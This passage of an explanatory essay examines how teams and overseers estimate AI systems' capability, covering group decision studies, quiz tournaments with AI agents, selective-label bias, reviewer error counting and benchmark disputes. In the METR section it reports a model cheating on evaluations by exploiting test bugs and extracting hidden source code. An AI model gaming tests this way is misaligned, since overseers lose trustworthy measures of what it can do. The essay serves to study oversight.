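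The order of the AI's right and wrong answers would also have made a good test of capability judgement. Its first nine answers were correct and six of its last ten were wrong, so a team that based its estimate on the early puzzles would have expected near-perfect performance just before the AI began to fail more often than not. Natali and colleagues collected questionnaire ratings of trust but no estimates of capability. Trust rose among both individuals and team members, and it ended significantly higher among team members, even though they were misled less often. With trust ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that teams were more easily misled.

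### Pairs who overruled the AI at the wrong times

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) studied 256 people in pairs. In each of three tasks, a pair had to find the best of ten travel routes based on cost and time. The two members first answered alone, then compared answers in a chat, received an AI system's recommendation and agreed on a route. The AI was right on two of the three tasks. The researchers varied how many facts the pairs had to consider, and whether those facts were exact or given as ranges and probabilities.

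| Tasks | Individuals' first answers right | Pairs' final answers right | Pairs agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| Eight facts | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Exact facts | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Uncertain facts | 45% | 51% | 43% |

Pairs improved on their members' first answers by 3 to 7 points in all conditions. Nobody worked alone with the AI, so the gain could have come from the partner, the AI or the extra time.

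The AI was right 67 per cent of the time in every condition. Pairs were right 91 per cent of the time when the facts were exact, so they had good reason to overrule the AI. When the facts were uncertain, they were right only 51 per cent of the time and would have done better to copy the AI's answer on every task, yet they agreed with it much less often than when the facts were exact.

The pairs seem to have misjudged how the AI's ability compared with their own, but fewer chance matches may also explain the result. When a problem is hard and has ten possible answers, people's answers scatter, so fewer of them match the AI's by coincidence. With three tasks, the pairs also had very little chance to find out how good the AI was. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju had expected uncertainty to make people rely on the AI more, and their result shows at least that uncertain pairs don't automatically defer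 to it.

### Quiz teams that chose their AI partners

The research that comes closest to testing joint judgements of capability used competitive quizzes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents, eight in each tournament. Outside participants had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are no longer among the strongest. Individual agents answered between 30 and 80 per cent of the tournament questions correctly.

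Before each round, teams took turns choosing two agents each. They knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they had to judge each agent's ability by watching it play. The researchers converted the order of the choices into a rating for each agent and compared it with the points the agent earned. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, where it was not statistically significant.

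This is good evidence that teams learned something about the agents' relative ability, although a correlation of 0.76 from only eight agents is very imprecise. The ratings also combine the choices of all the teams in a tournament, and teams choosing late could see what others had taken, so the figure doesn't measure how well any one team judged. Teams could also rank the agents correctly and still be wrong about their success rates.

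### When to silence an agent

Teams also had to decide whether to let an agent answer for them. In the "tossup" part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost the team 5 and barred the whole team from that question. One agent interrupted a question describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Its team muted it, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

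Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Gor and colleagues estimate that these teams gained 79 per cent of the extra points that perfect muting would have brought. The ninth, a strong team, muted its agents too readily and lost points the agents would have earned.

The timing was much less impressive. Only 9 per cent of mutings came at the best moment. Another 73 per cent came too late, and 18 per cent came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. (Gor and colleagues add that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. This can't be right if the other figures are, because the early ones could pull the average down by only 1.8 questions.)

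The best moment is a harsh standard because it assumes that a team knows in advance which questions each agent will get wrong. Even a team that knew an agent's exact success rate would usually miss that moment. Waiting also has some value when a decision can't be undone until the next game, because a team that watches a few more answers may lose 5 points but learns more about whether the agent is worth keeping. The share of possible points is therefore a fairer measure of the teams' judgement than the timing of their decisions.

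Muting an agent, like following its advice, shows only whether a team thought the agent was better or worse than the team itself. If an agent is right on 60 per cent of its interruptions, each is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points, ignoring the bonus questions that a right answer unlocks. A team that would average 6 points on those questions without help should mute the agent, but a team that would average 2 should keep it.

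### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the tournaments

In the "bonus" part of the game, a team first agreed on an answer without AI. It then saw answers from its two agents, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.6% |
| One of its two agents, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| Better of its two agents, chosen with hindsight | 77.5% |
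| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

Teams nearly always chose well. Gor and colleagues reported rates of 1.5 per cent for over-reliance, where a team gave up its own right answer for an agent's wrong one, and 3.7 per cent for under-reliance, where a team started wrong and failed to adopt an available right answer.

These figures look much better than the result of the COMPAS experiment, where groups followed 68 per cent of wrong predictions, partly because the COMPAS figure, unlike the tournament one, includes mistakes that the group would have made unaided.

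The format also made the agents' mistakes easier to spot. Quiz questions have many possible wrong answers, so two agents that give the same answer are probably both right. Teams most often revised their answers because the agents agreed, and those revisions were always right. Teams that relied on the agents' confidence scores were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. People judging a single program's answer to a yes-or-no question, as in the COMPAS experiment, have no such agreement to rely on.

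Teams still made mistakes when two wrong answers agreed. When a team's wrong first answer matched one agent's, the team failed to switch to the other agent's right answer 60.7 per cent of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer of their own more than 10 per cent of the time.

Teams that were good at the quiz weren't necessarily good at using the agents. Strong teams tended to rely on them too little and weak teams too much, while middling teams came closest to the right amount. Teams seemed to improve with practice. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 87.5 per cent later. Some of this improvement may not be due to learning, because the questions changed from round to round and weaker teams dropped out in the final stages.

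Gor and colleagues compared the teams' aided answers with their unaided answers and with the agents' answers, but not with those of single players using the same agents. One expert who had watched the agents for as long might have chosen and muted them just as well. The tournaments show that teams can learn which systems to use, but they didn't test whether teams learn this better than individuals do.

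### Explaining the differences

| Study | Did people answer before seeing the advice? | Who settled the answer? | Groups compared with solo users of the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | No | The pilot | No significant difference in errors |
| Chiang and colleagues | No | Everyone had to agree | Followed the AI more; no significant difference in accuracy |
| Natali and colleagues | Yes, alone | The team | Higher scores; less often misled |
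| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | Yes, alone | The pair | No solo users |
| Gor and colleagues | Yes, as a team | The team | No solo users |

The table suggests that groups do better when people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is plausible because a member who has already written down a different answer has something to defend. But the evidence is weak, because only one of the three experiments with solo users, the logic-puzzle experiment, had people answer first, and it had both groups and solo users do so. To test this, researchers would have to vary the order for both groups and individuals on the same task.

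The kind of task probably matters at least as much. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, as in Trouche and colleagues' experiments. But nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend, so groups have to settle disagreements about it some other way, and several did so by relying on COMPAS. The crews don't fit this explanation, because a co-pilot could have proved that the aid was wrong by pointing at a gauge. They seem to have had trouble noticing the error in the first place.

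For capability judgements, feedback is the most promising explanation. Quiz teams could see which agents had answered correctly and choose again before the next round. The groups working with COMPAS got feedback only during practice, which members did alone, and then decided just six cases together. Participants in Kelly and colleagues' study, who guessed an AI system's trivia scores, also improved once they saw the real scores. More feedback would presumably help individuals too, so it may explain why the quiz teams judged their agents well, yet give teams no advantage over one attentive person.

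## Measuring capability when the evaluators are wrong about the system

The quiz teams learned about their AI agents by watching them answer, but a team that muted an agent saw no more of its interruptions in that game. If muting it was a mistake, nothing afterwards would show that. Overseers' beliefs affect their evidence in much the same way at work, because overseers use those beliefs to decide which tasks to give the system and how closely to check the results.

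### Tasks the team never assigns

Suppose the clinic tries its referral tool on letters to a new department. The tool would get 80 per cent of them right, but nobody knows this yet. The clinic will keep using it there only if at least four of the first five letters are right. By chance, the tool will get three or fewer right 26 per cent of the time. The clinic would then go back to writing these letters by hand, and would see no further letters from the tool that could correct its low opinion. If the first five letters had instead made the tool look better than it is, the clinic would have kept using it, and later failures would have corrected the impression if somebody noticed them.

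If many clinics did this, those that carried on would have estimates close to 80 per cent, while those that stopped would have an average estimate of 55 per cent. The overall average would be about 73 per cent, and adding more clinics wouldn't bring it closer to the truth.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, a name Lakkaraju and colleagues gave it in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with their example of bail. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released them, so the records contain no outcomes for the people judges thought most dangerous. Medicine has a much older version called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that a diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only selected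 patients have the definitive test.

Using only the cases that have outcomes, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution, can give a misleading success rate. If the clinic gives the tool 120 of 200 letters and it gets 108 right, its rate is 90 per cent. It might have got all or none of the other 80 right, so its rate on all 200 could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent.

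Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why staff kept the 80 letters. If they kept them for reasons recorded in the files, such as urgency, the clinic can compare kept and delegated letters with the same recorded facts. But a nurse may have kept letters that "looked tricky" without writing down why, in which case the urgent letters she delegated would be easier than the urgent ones she kept. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single answer only if selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and every kind of case has some chance of being selected. Otherwise, it offers only partial results.

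A team that never delegates one kind of letter fails the second condition. The usual corrections give more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, but this team has no such cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the files record everything relevant. They propose using cases that experts consistently decide the same way. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if a whole team shares a mistaken view of an AI system, treating their agreement as evidence would add their mistake to the data.

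Unlike a judge, a clinic can run the tool on letters that staff are writing by hand anyway and compare the two versions without ever sending the tool's. If it does this for a random sample of every kind of letter, it can get the missing outcomes with some extra checking. For an AI agent that takes actions instead of writing drafts, the trial would need a test environment where mistakes do no harm.

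Having several overseers helps only if they don't all stop at the same time. If three reviewers each try the tool on five different letters, and each gives up if it succeeds on fewer than 80 per cent, all three give up only about 2 per cent of the time. Anyone who continues can tell the others what happened. If they pool their 15 letters and apply the same standard jointly, they all give up 35 per cent of the time. The difference is this large partly because the standard happens to equal the tool's true success rate. The pooled figure is a better estimate than any one reviewer's, but making it a rule that everyone must follow is harmful because no one collects further evidence once the group gives up.

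Selective delegation also makes some of the best current data on AI agents at work harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Agents with those two success rates would complete 52 per cent of their tasks if staff gave them equal numbers of each kind, and 68 per cent if four tasks in five were monitoring. Staff may instead have started to delegate harder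 work, in which case the rise in the overall rate understates the agents' improvement.

### Errors that nobody notices

Even if a system gets a fair sample of tasks, its record depends on what reviewers notice. If a is the share of outputs that are right and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

recorded success rate = 1 − d(1 − a)

A system that is right 70 per cent of the time makes 30 errors in 100 outputs. Reviewers who catch half of them record 15, and the record shows 85 per cent. (This assumes that they never mark a right output as wrong. False alarms push the record down, and could even hide the problem by cancelling out the missed errors.)

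If the reviewers knew they caught half of the errors, they could double their count, but the record doesn't show what share they caught. That share can also change with their opinion of the system. If they catch half of the errors and record 85 per cent of the work as correct, that result may persuade them to relax until they catch only a quarter. The recorded figure will then rise to 92.5 per cent, although the system is no better than before. This problem is harder to notice than giving a system too little work, because a team knows which tasks it has no data on but not which errors it has missed.

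### What a second reviewer's list can add

Two people who review the same outputs separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by a similar method, capture–recapture: they catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Suppose two reviewers each find 15 errors in the same 100 outputs, and an average of 7.5 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the errors on the first one's list. If she is just as good at finding the rest, then her 15 errors are half of all the errors there are:

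estimated errors = n₁ × n₂ / m = 15 × 15 / 7.5 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of errors that appear on both. The lists contain 22.5 different errors, so both reviewers missed about 7.5. Counting only one reviewer's errors would give the system a success rate of 85 per cent, and counting the errors on both lists would give 77.5 per cent, but the estimate gives the true rate of 70 per cent.

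A single batch gives only a rough answer. The overlap will typically be between 6 and 9 errors, and the estimate falls from about 38 to about 25 across that range.

The method can also fail systematically. If the two reviewers notice the same easy errors and share 12 of their 15, the estimate falls to 15 × 15 / 12, or about 19. Their lists contain 18 different errors, so they appear to have missed only one when they have missed 12. This would happen even without talking or copying if half of the 30 errors were easy and each reviewer found them 89 per cent of the time, while the other half were hard and each found them 11 per cent of the time. Shared error limits the value of averaging, and here it also makes the AI system look better than it is.

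Reviewers with different specialities cause the opposite mistake. If the doctor mostly finds clinical omissions and the administrator mostly finds wrong departments, they might share only 3 errors, and the formula would give 75.

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether a document or program needs another inspection. Several people inspect it separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects is used to estimate how many remain. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested the method on inspections with known numbers of defects in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the estimates could be much too low, as we would expect if some defects are harder to find than others. They recommended a version that allows for such differences,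 but it needs more than two inspectors to work well.

A clinic with three reviewers should therefore treat the result as a probable minimum number of errors, unless the reviewers specialise. It also has to keep each reviewer's list separate. If the reviewers discuss the letters first and hand in one agreed list, the clinic can't tell which errors each would have found alone, so it can't measure the overlap. Planting known errors among the letters measures d more directly, but only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

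### When a high opinion reduces checking

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang model how a person's belief about an AI system changes the effort they put into checking it. A worker has C hours to spend on projects. Each one takes t₀ hours to set up, after which the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result for t hours. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale (a measure of the resources behind it, such as model size and computing power) and α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of work. If the AI fails, the worker repairs the result with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

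(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses the t that would be best if the guess, α̂, were correct. That t satisfies

t + t₀ + 1 = e^(α̂s + t)

or is zero if the worker thinks the AI is good enough to need no review.

The table applies these formulas to an imaginary worker who has 400 hours, needs four hours to set up each project and repairs 63 per cent of wrong results by reviewing them for an hour. It compares an accurate belief with one in which α̂ is three times α.

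| AI alone is right | Overestimating worker thinks | Review per project, accurate belief | Review per project, overestimate | Successes, accurate belief | Successes, overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 0% | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 58 | 58 |
| 20% | 49% | 1.7 hours | 1.1 hours | 60 | 58 |
| 40% | 78% | 1.3 hours | 0.1 hours | 63 | 44 |
| 70% | 97% | 0.5 hours | none | 73 | 70 |
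| 90% | 99.9% | none | none | 90 | 90 |

When the worker's belief about the AI is accurate, a better AI always means more successes. With the overestimate, the worker loses 14 successes when the AI improves from 20 to 40 per cent, because the worker nearly stops reviewing while most of the AI's results are still wrong. At that point the worker would do better with no AI. Qi and Wang prove that a large enough overestimate always produces such a dip. Underestimating the AI wastes time on needless review and reduces the gains, but in their model it never makes a better AI harmful.

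The 70 per cent row is closer to many present uses. There, the worker who overestimates the AI has 70 successes and hands over 30 failed projects, compared with 73 successes and 16 failed projects for the accurate worker. The model treats a failure only as a missing success, so it would greatly understate the harm of overestimating the AI for an overseer whose job is to stop bad outputs.

Other assumptions in the model also favor the human reviewer. It assumes that the reviewer's chance of fixing a mistake doesn't depend on how hard the project was for the AI, although people and machines tend to fail on the same cases. It also assumes that review never makes a right answer wrong and that all projects are alike. The model is theoretical, and the table's figures depend on the hours chosen for it, so the model shows how overestimation could do damage but not how often it does.

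The model keeps the worker's belief fixed, which is plausible because the worker's own records would not correct an overestimate. In the 40 per cent row, a worker with an accurate belief catches 74 per cent of the AI's errors and records a success rate of 56 per cent, while the overestimating worker catches 9 per cent and records 95 per cent. Unless someone downstream reports the failures, the overestimating worker will conclude that the AI is even better than expected.

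Qi and Wang give further reasons why such beliefs may last. A system's performance varies so much between tasks that experience with it is hard to interpret, and a new model often arrives before people have understood the old one. Qi and Wang also cite a 2026 analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which a decision-maker learns whether a machine was right only after following its advice. The decision-maker may never gather enough evidence to tell whether the machine's decisions are better than their own.

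In the model, correcting a worker's overestimate of the AI always helps both the worker and the employer, but correcting a mild underestimate can lower the employer's profit. The employer pays for each use of the AI and the worker doesn't, so the employer wants more review per project than a worker who judged the AI accurately would choose. A sceptical worker provides that extra review.

### When the measured figure is disputed

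Random samples, separate lists and honest checking depend on there being a true figure to find. For the most capable systems, evaluators' estimates of it can differ by a factor of twenty.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

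| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

When a model cheats, the outcome of an honest attempt is missing, so nobody learns whether it could have done the task honestly. The standard rule counts these attempts as failures, which assumes that the model would have failed every time. Discarding them assumes that they were no different from the others, and it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes instead measures whether the model can get its result accepted by any means. All three figures depend on how much cheating METR detected, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule.

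METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, but it still judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. A team's estimate of 60 hours would have been more than five times too high, slightly too low or far too low, depending on a scoring rule that the team may never have discussed.

The second example concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden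 reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

The amount of reasoning the testers allowed also mattered, but only with the Standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter, Astra never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with no reasoning.

OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI clearly benefits from the higher figure, but its argument is sound for anyone who will use the model with those settings. ARC Prize sees one harness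 as a way to compare models under identical conditions and the other as a way to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it, and it now reports results from both.

Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8, still a very large improvement. The score measures how few moves a model needs compared with people, so an overseer would be wrong to read 62.7 per cent as "solves about six games in ten". OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

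Uneven comparisons continue. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those nine tasks make up 7.4 per cent of the test, so Fable's full score could fall anywhere in a 7.4-point range depending on how it would have done on them, and that range is larger than Astra's lead.

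### Newer measurements and harder references

METR has since changed its tests, which now include much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published updated results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand and gives no reason to settle on any of the three figures for Sol.

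At OpenAI, agents completed slightly under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a much lower success rate than in METR's tests. The systems and tasks differ, so the two figures needn't conflict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap partly to the tests, which favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them. An overseer who predicted that an agent would complete half of all three-hour tasks could therefore be about right for OpenAI's research and much too low for METR's tests.

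METR now tests some work that is not marked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, finding none useful. Such tests are closer to real work, but their reference value is a joint judgement by people, who can share errors and miss faults.

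### What to settle before anyone estimates

A team can't be right or wrong about "how good the tool is" until it has said what would count as the answer. The clinic might settle the matter like this before its reviewers write down their estimates:

- **The system.** The version installed on 1 March, with full access to patients' notes and the settings that staff normally use.
- **The tasks.** 300 letters drawn at random from everything the clinic sends that month, including kinds it doesn't give the tool, with separate results for urgent and routine ones.
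- **Success.** The unedited draft names the right department, sets the right urgency and omits nothing that the hospital needs. A draft that gets there by copying an earlier referral counts as a failure.
- **The checking.** Two doctors mark every draft without seeing each other's verdicts or the reviewers' estimates, and a third settles disagreements. The clinic keeps both lists of errors and uses their overlap to estimate what both doctors missed.
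- **Missing results.** If the tool crashes or refuses, the letter counts as a failure and the clinic reports how many there were.
- **The margin.** With 300 letters and a success rate near 70 per cent, the result could be off by about 5 points either way, so the clinic won't call an estimate of 73 better than one of 68.

Some of these choices are arbitrary. Someone who only wants usable letters could reasonably count a copied draft as a success. The clinic can report the result under both rules, as METR did, provided the reviewers said beforehand which rule their estimates were for. Otherwise, each reviewer can pick the rule that makes their estimate look best.
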